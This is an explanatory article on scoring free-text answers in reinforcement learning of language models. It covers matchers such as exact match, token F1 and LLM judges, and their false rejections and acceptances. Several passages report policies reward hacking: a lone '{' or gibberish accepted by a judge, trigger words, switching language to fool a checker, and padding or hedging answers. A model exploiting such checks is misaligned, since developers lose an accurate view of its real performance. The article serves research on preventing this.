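# Rewarding free-text answers when many wordings are correct

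## Why is it hard to reward an answer that can be worded in many ways?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs, whereas supervised training gives it examples to copy. Developers apply reinforcement learning to language models after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Each output needs a score, called a reward. In mathematics and programming, a short program can often compute the reward by comparing a number with an answer key or running code against tests. Names, labels and short descriptions are harder to score because the training data usually contains only one or a few correct wordings for each question, while a language model can produce many others that are equally correct. Scoring them requires a procedure for judging which answers mean the same as the wording in the data, and the model learns from those judgments even when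 they are wrong.

The *policy* is the language model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. The *reference answer* is the wording given as correct in the data. A *matcher* is any procedure that decides whether, or how far, an answer means the same as the reference answer. It makes a *false rejection* when it marks a correct answer wrong, and a *false acceptance* when it marks a wrong or empty answer correct.

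### From an answer to an update

Suppose the policy is given a photograph and has to identify what it shows, and the reference answer is "golden-winged warbler". (The bird comes from *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, in which Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) trained an image model to give narrower names without making more mistakes.) The policy writes several answers to the question, which differ because it draws each word at random according to its probabilities. The matcher gives each answer a reward, typically between 0 and 1. An update then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the better-scoring answers more probable and the worse-scoring ones less so, and the process repeats with the next question. The policy is never given the reference answer, which affects it only through the rewards.

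Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, ran this loop on a model with under a billion parameters, using questions that take several Wikipedia searches to answer. The model attempted each question five times, and the reward depended only on each attempt's final answer. Their best run raised the share of answers that equalled a reference answer, averaged over seven benchmarks, from 0.092 to 0.352.

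The update rule in that work, and in much of the field, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with the others in its group. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of answer i is

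Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and the size sets the strength of the push. Two further parts of the method restrain each update, by capping how far one step can usefully move an answer's probability and by penalising drift away from a frozen copy of the model.

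One group is worth working by hand. Let the matcher be *exact match*, which gives reward 1 if the answer equals a reference answer once case, punctuation and articles are gone, and 0 otherwise. The policy writes "Golden-winged Warbler.", "Vermivora chrysoptera", "warbler", "bird" and "blue-winged warbler". The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.2. The squared distances from the mean are 0.64 once and 0.04 four times, 0.80 in all; a fifth of that is 0.16, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.4. So the first answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +2, and each of the others has (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5. (This divides by G, the convention that *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) writes out. Dividing by G − 1 gives +1.79 and −0.45.)

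"Vermivora chrysoptera" is the scientific name of the golden-winged warbler, and the blue-winged warbler is a different species, but the update penalises both answers equally. If the matcher had recognised the scientific name, the rewards would have been 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.49. The two correct names would each have had an advantage of +1.22, and the other three answers −0.82. Recognising that one wording would therefore have made the update reinforce it instead of penalising it, and would have changed the advantage of every other answer in the group.

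Jayadas and colleagues point out that if all the answers in a group have the same reward, the formula gives each an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the group, however many of the answers were wrong. The same happens when a group contains five correct answers in five wordings and the matcher recognises none of them. If the reward is 0 or 1 and only one answer in a group of G is rewarded, that answer has an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 2 in a group of five and nearly 8 in the groups of 64 that *DeepSeekMath* used. A rewarded answer is therefore reinforced more strongly the rarer it is in its group, even if the matcher rewarded it by mistake.

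### Ways of being right in other words

Exact match can mark a correct answer wrong because its wording differs from the reference. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) had people judge 12 systems' answers to 301 factual questions. The judges accepted 493 answers that exact match had marked wrong. One of the systems, the language model InstructGPT with no worked examples in its prompt, wrote sentences, while the references were short phrases. Its accuracy was 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment.

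Some differences are only in spelling or format, such as a hyphen ("s-block" for "s block"), a capital letter or a full stop. A program can remove most of these by rule, though units require some arithmetic ("0.5–1.4 m" for "50–140 cm"). Aliases are harder to match because their spelling doesn't show that they refer to the same thing. Matching "Jicheng" to "Peking", both former names of Beijing, requires outside knowledge, as does matching "Vermivora chrysoptera" to "golden-winged warbler".

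A paraphrase says the same thing without using an established second name, as when a system answers "He never graduated from the university" and the reference is "no". *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and also finds that equivalence can depend on the question. "Secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers" only because the question asked which teachers were retiring. A matcher that compares the two answers without using the question can get this right only by luck.

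Some answers contain the reference plus extra words, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" when the reference is "1995". The extra words are usually harmless. *Glance-or-Gaze* (2026) uses a language model to score answers during training and instructs it to accept "Paris, the capital of France" when the reference is "Paris", but to reject an answer if its extra details are false and change whether it is valid.

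Broader and narrower names differ in *specificity*, or how narrow a correct name is. They pose a problem beyond recognition, because "warbler" is true of the bird in the photograph but does not mean the same as "golden-winged warbler". Kamalloo and colleagues counted such answers as correct. When the question was when the fiftieth star joined the American flag, they accepted "1960" as well as "July 4, 1960". Their judges saw a question and an answer, and did not know which answers were references. Bulian and colleagues had their raters compare an answer with the reference, and required it to keep all the relevant information and add nothing misleading or superfluous. Under that definition "warbler" fails, but an answer that adds relevant detail to a vaguer reference passes. The first group measured whether an answer is right and the second whether it can replace the reference, and anyone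 who builds a reward has to choose between these measures.

In the sample of 493, 50.3% fell into a category that covers spelling, aliases, paraphrase and added words, and 15.0% were differences in specificity. Another 20.6% came from questions with several right answers, only some of which the data listed. The remaining 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong references, and no method of comparing an answer with its reference can correct a wrong reference.

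### Answers that only look right

A near neighbour is an answer that resembles the reference but means something else. "Blue-winged warbler" differs from the right name by one colour, and the two birds are close relatives, so the answers are similar in both spelling and subject matter. In a purer example from Bulian and colleagues, the reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP", a claim about classes of computational problems. The answer "P is not equal to NP" makes a different claim, but it shares nearly all the reference's words and scores 0.84 out of 1 on word overlap.

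A hedged answer names two candidates without choosing between them. "Golden-winged warbler or blue-winged warbler" contains the reference answer word for word, as does the harmless sentence about Michael Jordan, so a matcher that tolerates added words has to check whether those words change the answer. A numeric answer can be hedged with a range. The instructions in *Glance-or-Gaze* also accept a range that contains the right value, and under that clause alone, widening a range never makes it less likely to be accepted.

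The empty answer is a blank, a stray punctuation mark or an opening phrase with nothing after it. Test designers worry little about it because few test-takers submit one. It belongs on the list because some language models used as matchers have approved an answer that was only a colon, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of matchers' errors.

Six answers to the bird photograph cover most of these cases, and they make a convenient trial for any matcher:

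| Answer | Relation to "golden-winged warbler" | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "Golden-winged Warbler." | same name, different format | correct |
| "Vermivora chrysoptera" | alias (scientific name) | correct |
| "warbler" | broader name | true, less specific |
| "bird" | much broader name | true, hardly informative |
| "blue-winged warbler" | near neighbour | wrong |
| "golden-winged warbler or blue-winged warbler" | hedge | wrong, since it does not choose |

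Only the first, second and fifth rows are indisputable. How much reward "warbler" should get, if any, depends on what the developer wants the model to do when it is unsure.

### The four kinds of matcher

- String comparison looks at characters or words. Besides exact match there is *containment match*, which gives 1 if a reference answer appears anywhere inside the answer, and *token F1*, the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that are in the reference and the share of the reference's words that are in the answer.
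- An *alias set* is a stored list of wordings that all count as the same answer.
- *Embedding similarity* has a neural network turn each text into vectors and measures how close they lie, usually by the cosine of the angle between them.
- An *LLM judge* is a language model that developers prompt or train to say whether an answer agrees with the reference answer.

### Grading a test and giving a reward

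People built most of these tools to grade tests, and it is tempting to pick the one that grades best and use it as the reward. The two jobs differ in what happens after the verdict. When a matcher grades a test, the answers already exist and the verdict does not change them. A matcher that errs on 5% of them gives a score that is somewhat off. If it is too strict with every system alike, the ranking may even survive. On 444 older questions whose references were flexible text patterns, Kamalloo and colleagues found that the patterns understated accuracy by 9.9% on average, yet put seven systems in the same order as human judges did, apart from two versions of InstructGPT. (Exact match on their other benchmark did much worse, because its strictness fell unevenly: its ranking had a correlation of only 0.23 with the human one.)

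In training, the grader's verdicts determine which answers the policy learns to write. Uniform strictness no longer cancels out, because GRPO compares answers to the same question with each other, so a correct answer in a rejected wording scores below one in an accepted wording. False acceptances are worse, because a grading error that almost no answer triggers at first becomes common if the policy hits on it once or twice and the update makes it more probable. This is *reward hacking*, in which the measured reward rises but the model does the task no better. It requires no intention, only many samples and a rule that reinforces whatever scores well. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million scored answers. A flaw triggered by one answer in a hundred thousand would appear about fifty times in such a run,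 even if learning did not make it more frequent.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a judge became more accurate but worked less well as a reward. The researchers trained a policy on mathematics with a rule-based matcher and a small LLM judge that rechecked the answers the rules rejected. They then fine-tuned the judge, which raised its recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) from 0.68 to 0.73 on a fixed set of labelled answers. But about 450 iterations into training with the fine-tuned judge, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o, a stronger model that checked samples of the policy's answers, found fewer and fewer of them correct. The policy had begun to answer with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the judge accepted. Even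 the best checkpoint from that run averaged 55.6 on mathematics benchmarks, against 57.3 with the original judge and 55.0 with rules alone.

Accuracy did not cause the failure, though. Another fine-tuned judge in the same study, which gives a verdict without written reasoning, was more accurate, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a separate property from resistance to a policy that keeps producing new ones, and testing one gives only weak evidence about the other. Gupta and Joshi reach the same view across their 58 studies, and add that an error's effect on learning depends more on whether the policy can reproduce it than on how often it occurs.

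Training can also exploit a tolerant reward when none of its individual verdicts is wrong. *SanSi* (2026) describes a generator of short answers whose reward often gave an answer with one added word the same score as the shorter form. Because the reward did not favor brevity, answers grew from an average of 2.6 words to 5.5 under one version of it. Exact match fell from 32.5% to 9.6%, while the share that a more lenient grader counted as correct barely changed, from 37.0% to 37.5%.

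One response is to avoid learned matchers wherever a rule will do. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises choosing tasks that a program can check, because a policy can exploit errors in a learned approximation. DeepSeek made the same choice for R1's reasoning tasks. The advice is harder to apply to short free-text answers, because exact match is the rule that penalized "Vermivora chrysoptera" as much as the wrong bird. For general requests, where no rule applied, DeepSeek used learned reward models, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, after finding that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

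## How do the matcher's mistakes change what the model learns?

A matcher's mistakes can be random, or they can depend on how the answer is worded. Random mistakes weaken the reward signal, but correct answers still earn more reward on average. Mistakes that depend on wording also let the policy earn reward by changing how it phrases its answers.

### Mistakes that ignore the wording

Let p be the policy's true accuracy, t the share of correct answers the matcher accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect matcher has t = 1 and f = 0. False rejections lower t, and false acceptances raise f.

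If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, correct answers contribute pt to the average reward and wrong answers contribute (1 − p)f:

average reward = pt + (1 − p)f = f + (t − f)p

Training moves the policy's parameters along the gradient of this quantity, the direction in which it rises fastest. If t and f are constants, only p depends on the parameters, so

gradient of average reward = (t − f) × gradient of p

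This is the gradient a perfect matcher would give, multiplied by t − f. With t = 0.97 and f = 0.02, the multiplier is 0.95, and the policy learns almost as fast as it would with a perfect matcher. With t = 0.6 and f = 0.1, it learns at half speed. If t equals f, the verdicts carry no information, and if t is below f, training makes the policy worse.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average gap in advantage between a correct and a wrong answer then becomes (t − f)/σ, where σ = √(m(1 − m)) and m is the average reward. Since σ is positive, the division cannot reverse the update for a question, but it changes how much each kind of mistake shrinks the gap. At p = 0.2, a perfect matcher gives a gap of 2.5. A matcher that rejects half of the correct answers and all of the wrong ones (t = 0.5, f = 0) gives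 1.67. One that accepts all of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones (t = 1, f = 0.5) gives 1.02, although t − f is the same. At p = 0.8, the last two figures are swapped. So false acceptances shrink the gap more on questions the policy usually gets wrong, and false rejections shrink it more on questions the policy usually gets right.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, using 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program against its tests, then randomly flipped some of the verdicts at rates they chose. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

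| t | f | t − f | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results follow t − f closely. The two runs at 0.3 differ in the direction the formula gives for a policy whose answers are mostly wrong.

Random mistakes may do more than slow training. Rad and colleagues argue that whenever t exceeds f, the policy eventually becomes as accurate as it would with perfect verdicts, after roughly 1/(t − f) times as many steps, but their runs stopped too early to show this. Their argument also leaves out GRPO's penalty for drifting away from the original model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with the penalty the final accuracy is strictly lower, because a weaker reward signal lets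 the penalty keep the policy closer to where it started. The formula also doesn't account for differences between models. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, against 75.9% with none flipped. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, where t − f is still 0.4.

How the random mistakes are grouped matters too. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and corrupted 10% of the rewards in several ways. Inverting the verdicts on a whole group of answers reverses every advantage in it, so the average update keeps its direction and 80% of its size. The model finished at 0.883, against 0.884 with clean rewards. Inverting the verdicts on individual answers also distorts the average that GRPO uses to judge the rest of the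 group. Those runs finished at 0.863, though there were only two of them.

All of this theory assumes that mistakes are independent of the wording. In the model of Rad and colleagues, the chance of a flip depends only on whether the answer is correct. El Mansouri and colleagues let the rates differ between questions, but not between two wrong answers to the same question. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a question came up again, which they note does not model a persistent blind spot. Matchers for free text do have such blind spots. For example, exact match wrongly rejects "Vermivora chrysoptera" every time.

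### Mistakes that depend on the wording

Once the verdict depends on the wording, t and f are averages over the wordings that the policy uses, and training can change them. The gradient gains two terms:

gradient of average reward = (t − f) × gradient of p + (1 − p) × gradient of f + p × gradient of t

The first term still trains the model to do the task. The second term pushes wrong answers towards wordings that the matcher wrongly accepts, and it has the most weight when the policy is usually wrong. The third term pushes correct answers towards wordings that the matcher accepts.

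Suppose a policy answers 20% of questions correctly (p = 0.2), and the matcher accepts 97% of correct answers (t = 0.97) and 2% of wrong ones (f = 0.02). Most people would call that a good matcher. Trying to answer each question earns an average reward of 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.21. But if the matcher wrongly accepts one particular wording 70% of the time, perhaps a stock phrase with no answer in it, using that wording on every question earns 0.70. A correct answer still earns more, at 0.97, but the policy produces one only 20% of the time. Trying to answer becomes the better strategy only when accuracy passes (0.70 − 0.02)/0.95, or about 72%. If the policy switches to the phrase before then, its accuracy stops improving.

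The policy must first write the phrase, and we can't tell from the arithmetic whether it will. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they had a perfect checker and could add faults to it one at a time. With the perfect checker, their two models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. Randomly misjudging 20% or 50% of either the wrong answers or the correct ones mostly delayed learning.

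Accepting any answer that contained a chosen word did more harm, and how much depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with no faults. In the "Certainly" runs, the models opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. Accuracy rose at first, but stalled once nearly every answer earned the reward, because there were no differences in reward within each group to learn from. In the "python" runs, accuracy fell almost to zero as the models wrote something like a program and followed it with an invented result.

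To predict which triggers would do this, Egashira and colleagues measured whether the untrained model's answers were more or less accurate when they contained a given phrase. Rewarding a common phrase that went with worse answers led to collapse, and rewarding one that went with better answers led to a plateau. Rare phrases that went with worse answers tended to disappear. Gupta and Joshi add that the model did not exploit one trigger in the study, which worked only half the time, so a wording that gets more reward than answering in good faith does not always take over.

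The checker's initial error rate did not reliably predict how training ended. In another version, the checker accepted wrong results within a margin on either side of the true sum, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly all wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues then removed half of the margin, so that the checker accepted wrong results either only above the true sum or only below it. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start, yet training ended worse, especially for the larger model, probably because the remaining mistakes all pushed the model's estimates in the same direction.

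The researchers planted these faults, and natural ones can be milder. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that were too weak to catch some bugs. It found that false acceptances persisted through training without growing, even though close to half of the reward the tests gave went to programs with real bugs. One plausible reason is that a bug missed by one problem's tests is of little use on the next problem, whereas a stock phrase that a matcher wrongly accepts may work on every question.

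### When only one phrasing earns the reward

False rejections affect learning through the third term of the gradient. Suppose the policy is right 20% of the time, but the matcher accepts only one phrasing, which the policy uses in a tenth of its correct answers. Its average reward is 0.02, assuming no false acceptances. Using that phrasing every time would raise the reward to 0.20 with no change in accuracy, so the policy will probably learn the phrasing first. This may do no harm if the developer wanted that phrasing anyway.

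The matcher's mistakes do more harm before the policy has found the phrasing that the matcher accepts. In a group of eight answers, the matcher has a 0.98⁸, or 85%, chance of rejecting all eight. If it accepted every correct wording, the chance would be 0.8⁸, or 17%. The policy learns nothing from a group in which all eight rewards are identical, so most of the computation is wasted.

Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case, a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. At first it rejected almost every answer. Then the Qwen model began answering in Chinese, and the OLMo model began padding its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but late in training.

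In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured false rejections by a widely used rule-based matcher for mathematics. They had two language models re-examine 226,000 model-written answers that the matcher had rejected. Both models judged 38.5% of these rejected answers correct, and a manual check of 200 of the answers judged correct found one error. This percentage is different from 1 − t, the share of correct answers that were rejected. The most common cause of false rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, so they may be more common in tasks where every answer is ordinary language.

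Early in training, the matcher found no correct answer for 50% of the questions, compared with 35% when language models judged the answers. Xu and colleagues then trained a small judge, TinyV, to recheck only the answers that the matcher had rejected. With TinyV, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. Using TinyV increased computing time by 6%. Most of the first model's gain came from a benchmark of answers that are hard to verify, where its accuracy rose by ten points. Its accuracy rose by one point on the standard MATH test and fell slightly on a set of competition problems.

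False rejections may lower the model's final score as well as slow its training. Huang and colleagues found that training with a rule-based matcher alone led to scores 2.3 points lower than training with the same rules backed by a judge, and further training did not shrink the gap. On general science questions, where the rules accepted only 47% of correct answers, the gap was 3.6 points.

A strict matcher can also give a policy that is mostly wrong too little reward to learn from. When Jayadas and colleagues compared three rewards on their small search model, exact match came last in all three pairings by step 180, averaging 0.271 against 0.305 and 0.307 for the two rewards that gave partial credit. They suspect that every answer scored zero in too many groups, but they did not record the spread of rewards within groups. One of the exact-match runs later recovered to 0.318, so a slow start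 could explain part of the gap.

### Measuring t and f

A developer can estimate the two rates by sampling the policy's answers and having people mark each one right or wrong without seeing the matcher's verdict. Suppose 500 answers include 100 correct ones, of which the matcher accepted 97, and 400 wrong ones, of which it accepted 8. The estimates are t = 0.97 and f = 0.02, with a 95% interval for f of about 1% to 4%. People need to label both accepted and rejected answers, because labeling only the accepted ones shows how many of them are wrong but gives neither t nor f.

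Human labels are slow to collect, so researchers often use a small set of them to validate a stronger model, which then labels the rest. Huang and colleagues had two people mark 1,000 answers and compared their verdicts with GPT-4o's. Agreement was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they then used GPT-4o to label the 8,000 answers in their main test set. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a method that needs no judge. It rewrites an answer in a way that is certain to preserve the meaning, so that any rejection is a false rejection, or in a way that is certain to change it, so that any acceptance is a false acceptance. For names and descriptions, few rewrites are that certain beyond changes to spelling, format and known aliases.

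The estimated rates can also be used to correct the update. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated how often existing reward models erred and adjusted the training signal accordingly, which improved mathematics results by up to 6.7 percentage points. However, the correction treats mistakes as random, and two averages cannot show which wordings cause them. Suppose the phrase that the matcher accepts 70% of the time makes up one wrong answer in a thousand. It adds 0.0007 to f, and a sample of 400 wrong answers has a two-in-three chance of missing it. If training leads the model to use the phrase in every answer, f rises to 0.70 even though the matcher has not changed.

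This is why a measurement made before training goes out of date. A measurement of t can go out of date too. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based matchers recognised a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solved harder questions with more complicated answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

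Training logs cannot show whether the answers the matcher accepted were right, so checking them requires new labels. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the complete record of questions, answers, rewards and gradients would look the same either way, because correctness affects training only through the matcher's verdicts. Reward can therefore rise while accuracy falls. If the matcher goes from accepting 40% of answers to accepting 60%, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from a tenth to half, true accuracy falls from 36% to 30%.

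How often a trusted check is needed depends on the fault. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with their perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this at one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required doing it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger wording and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

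## What happens when the reward compares strings?

A reward that compares strings needs no second model, takes almost no compute and always gives the same answer the same score. Developers have used it heavily to train search agents, which are language models that can query a search engine before they answer. According to the survey *Deep Research* (2025), Search-R1 was trained with exact match, while DeepResearcher and R1-Searcher were trained with token F1. Comparisons of these two rewards have produced contradictory results, and much of the difference has little to do with wording.

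### Three rules and six answers

Exact match, containment match and token F1 all start by normalising both texts. The usual procedure comes from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. As *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes it, a program lowercases the text, removes punctuation and articles, and collapses repeated spaces. Other languages need different rules, so the official program for MKQA, a multilingual question set, also removes Spanish and Arabic articles and splits Chinese and Japanese into characters.

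Exact match then requires the two texts to be identical, and containment match requires only that the answer contain the reference. Token F1, the harmonic mean of word precision and word recall, simplifies to

token F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

If the data lists several references, the answer gets its best score against any of them.

SQuAD's normalisation deletes hyphens without leaving a space, so "golden-winged warbler" becomes two words, "goldenwinged" and "warbler". The six answers to the bird photograph then score as follows.

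| Answer | Exact match | Containment match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Golden-winged Warbler." | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| "Vermivora chrysoptera" | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| "warbler" | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| "bird" | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| "blue-winged warbler" | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "golden-winged warbler or blue-winged warbler" | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |

Containment match gives the hedge full marks. Token F1 gives half marks to the wrong species and nothing to the correct scientific name. Its partial credit also depends on how the program treats hyphens. If the program replaced each hyphen with a space, the reference would have three words. "Blue-winged warbler" would share two of them and rise to 0.67, while "warbler" would fall to 0.50, so the wrong species would earn more than a true but broader name.

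Suppose these six answers form one GRPO group. Their mean token F1 is 0.46. The wrong species and the hedge score above that, so the update makes them more probable (advantages of +0.12 and +0.32). It penalizes the scientific name as much as "bird", with an advantage of −1.27 for each. Exact match would give the wrong species and the hedge advantages of −0.45. But partial credit helps when the policy never produces the right name. If a group contains only "warbler" and "bird", exact match gives every answer 0 and the policy learns nothing, while token F1 makes "warbler" more probable.

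### How often exact match is wrong

Bulian and colleagues collected predictions on SQuAD questions that matched no reference answer, and asked raters to compare them with the references. The raters judged 55% of these pairs equivalent. The share ranged from 70% on SQuAD's training questions to about 45% in the test portion of the study's data, depending on the source of the predictions.

The share of all correct answers that exact match rejected was much smaller. On SQuAD's development questions, exact match scored three systems at 71.6%, 88.6% and 89.8% accuracy, while human judges scored them at 83.3%, 96.7% and 96.8%. Exact match therefore missed about 14%, 8% and 7% of the correct answers, with the largest share missed for the weakest system. The conditions favoured exact match, because the systems copied their answers from the passage and each question had three references on average.

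Language models that write freely fare worse under exact match. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, first used exact match, then had native speakers and a jury review the answers it had not credited. Exact match had missed about 47% of the answers finally scored as correct. Some of these were different solutions to the riddle, which no comparison with the reference could have recognised. Of all the responses scored by rules or people, native speakers put 6.2% in this category. The review raised most models' accuracy by 64% to 166% relative to their exact-match scores, generally more for weaker models, and moved Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking from fifth place to third.

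In medicine, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that physicians rated 59.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correct on questions where no model had reproduced the reference exactly. A policy that gave the same answers would have received no exact-match reward on any of those questions.

Token F1 gives partial credit when wordings differ slightly, but its value does not measure how correct an answer is. In the SQuAD data, "rain" scores 0.67 against "infrequent rain", although it drops the word that answers the question about Southern California's weather. An answer that added relevant detail to a vague reference scored only 0.14. Bulian and colleagues found many equivalent answers at every level of token F1 above zero. With a cut-off at 0.5, token F1 agreed with the raters on 76% of the test pairs, compared with 55% for exact match,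 which rejects all of them.

### Rewarding extra words

Under containment match, adding a word to an answer almost never lowers the reward, and adding another candidate answer can raise it. In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter (7B) model on each of the three string rewards in turn. Under containment match, the model often wrote long answers that included the correct one among a lot of irrelevant information.

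Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, describe the same behaviour under a reward that they call exact match. In preliminary experiments, their policy wrote excessively long answers, which were more likely to include the right one, and they switched to token F1. Strict exact match gives 0 to a correct answer with even one extra word, so the original reward was probably containment match. They define exact match strictly for evaluation but do not say whether the reward followed the same rule, and they give no figures for these experiments.

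Token F1 does charge for extra words, because each one enlarges the denominator. But it can still favour naming two candidates over choosing one. Suppose the policy is considering two names of equal length with no words in common, and gives them probabilities p₁ and p₂, with p₁ the larger. Writing the likelier name alone earns p₁ on average. Writing both names side by side earns 2/3 whenever either is right, since the answer contains the whole reference but is twice as long as it needs to be. The list therefore earns more if

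2/3 × (p₁ + p₂) > p₁, which simplifies to p₂ > p₁/2

So a policy trained on token F1 gains by listing two names whenever the second is more than half as likely as the first. Exact match never rewards a list. Listing both warblers doesn't help under token F1, because naming the wrong one still earns 0.50. If one of the two names is right, giving the likelier one earns at least 0.75 on average, while listing both earns only 0.57.

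*MaskSearch* (2025) reports that a policy first rewarded for word recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, padded its answers with irrelevant information. When the researchers added a length penalty, the answers became much shorter, but the policy used the remaining space to list candidate answers. The researchers finally replaced string comparison with a model-based reward.

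### Does exact match or token F1 train a better model?

Song and colleagues trained models on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two sets of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and tested them on these and a third set, Bamboogle. The model trained on exact match did worst, even when answers were scored by exact match. Averaged over the three sets, its answers matched exactly 36.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% after training on containment match and 53.0% after training on token F1.

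However, the comparison is flawed because the runs differed in more than the matcher. The exact-match and containment rewards were +1 for a match and −1 otherwise, while token F1 ranged from 0 to 1. All three runs had the same penalty of 2 for badly formatted output. Relative to that penalty, the gap between a correct and a wrong answer was twice as large in the exact-match run as in the token-F1 run.

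The deficit was also concentrated in particular benchmarks. On HotpotQA, the model trained on exact match scored 55.0%, slightly ahead of the one trained on containment match. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it scored 29.0%, against 55.4% for the model trained on token F1. Its score there was almost the same under more lenient measures that would have credited correct but badly worded answers (29.0% by containment match and 30.0% by token F1). Almost every answer that missed the reference therefore shared no words with it, so these answers were probably missing or wrong. With one run per reward, chance could also have contributed.

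Jayadas and colleagues ran a more careful comparison on their 0.8-billion-parameter model, with three random seeds for each reward. The rewards were exact match, token F1, and token F1 with a floor of 0.1 for well-formed answers that shared no words with the reference. By step 180, exact match was the worst reward at every seed. On average, it also came last by token F1 (0.340, against 0.393 and 0.389 for the other two rewards) and by containment match (0.300, against 0.370 and 0.353), a metric that none of the policies had trained on. If the reward made no difference, a reward chosen in advance would finish last at all three seeds with probability 1/27, or about 4%, and some reward would do so with probability 11%.

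The figures support the researchers' suspicion that in too many groups every attempt scored zero. At the start of training, fewer than 5% of attempts matched exactly. If every question had been equally hard, about 79% of the groups of five would have contained no match, and uneven difficulty makes the share higher. The match rate in the exact-match runs peaked at about 22% during training, and the same calculation still gives roughly 30% at that rate.

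Most of the deficit of the policy trained on exact match seems to come from unfinished attempts. On questions that need several facts, it ran out of turns or gave no readable answer in 22.8% of attempts, compared with 12.7% under token F1 and 5.0% under token F1 with the floor. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the exact-match policy was right 38.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% and 34.1% for the other two. Those attempts may have covered easier questions, since each policy finished a different selection.

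Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found the opposite ranking. They trained 3B and 7B models on Search-R1's data with PPO. At both sizes, rewarding token F1 gave worse results than rewarding exact match, even when the results were measured by token F1 (0.471 against 0.496 for the 7B model). The table gives the average exact-match rate after training. The studies use different benchmarks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

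| Study | Model | Update rule | Exact match as reward | Token F1 as reward | Token F1 plus an incentive to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 7B | Reinforce++ | 36.3% | not tested | 53.0% |
| Xu, Lu and colleagues | 7B | PPO | 42.2% | 39.1% | 42.9% |
| Xu, Lu and colleagues | 3B | PPO | 29.7% | 28.8% | 32.1% |
| Jayadas and colleagues | 0.8B | GRPO | 27.1% | 30.5% | 30.7% |

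(The incentive in the first row is the format penalty, which also applied to the exact-match run.)

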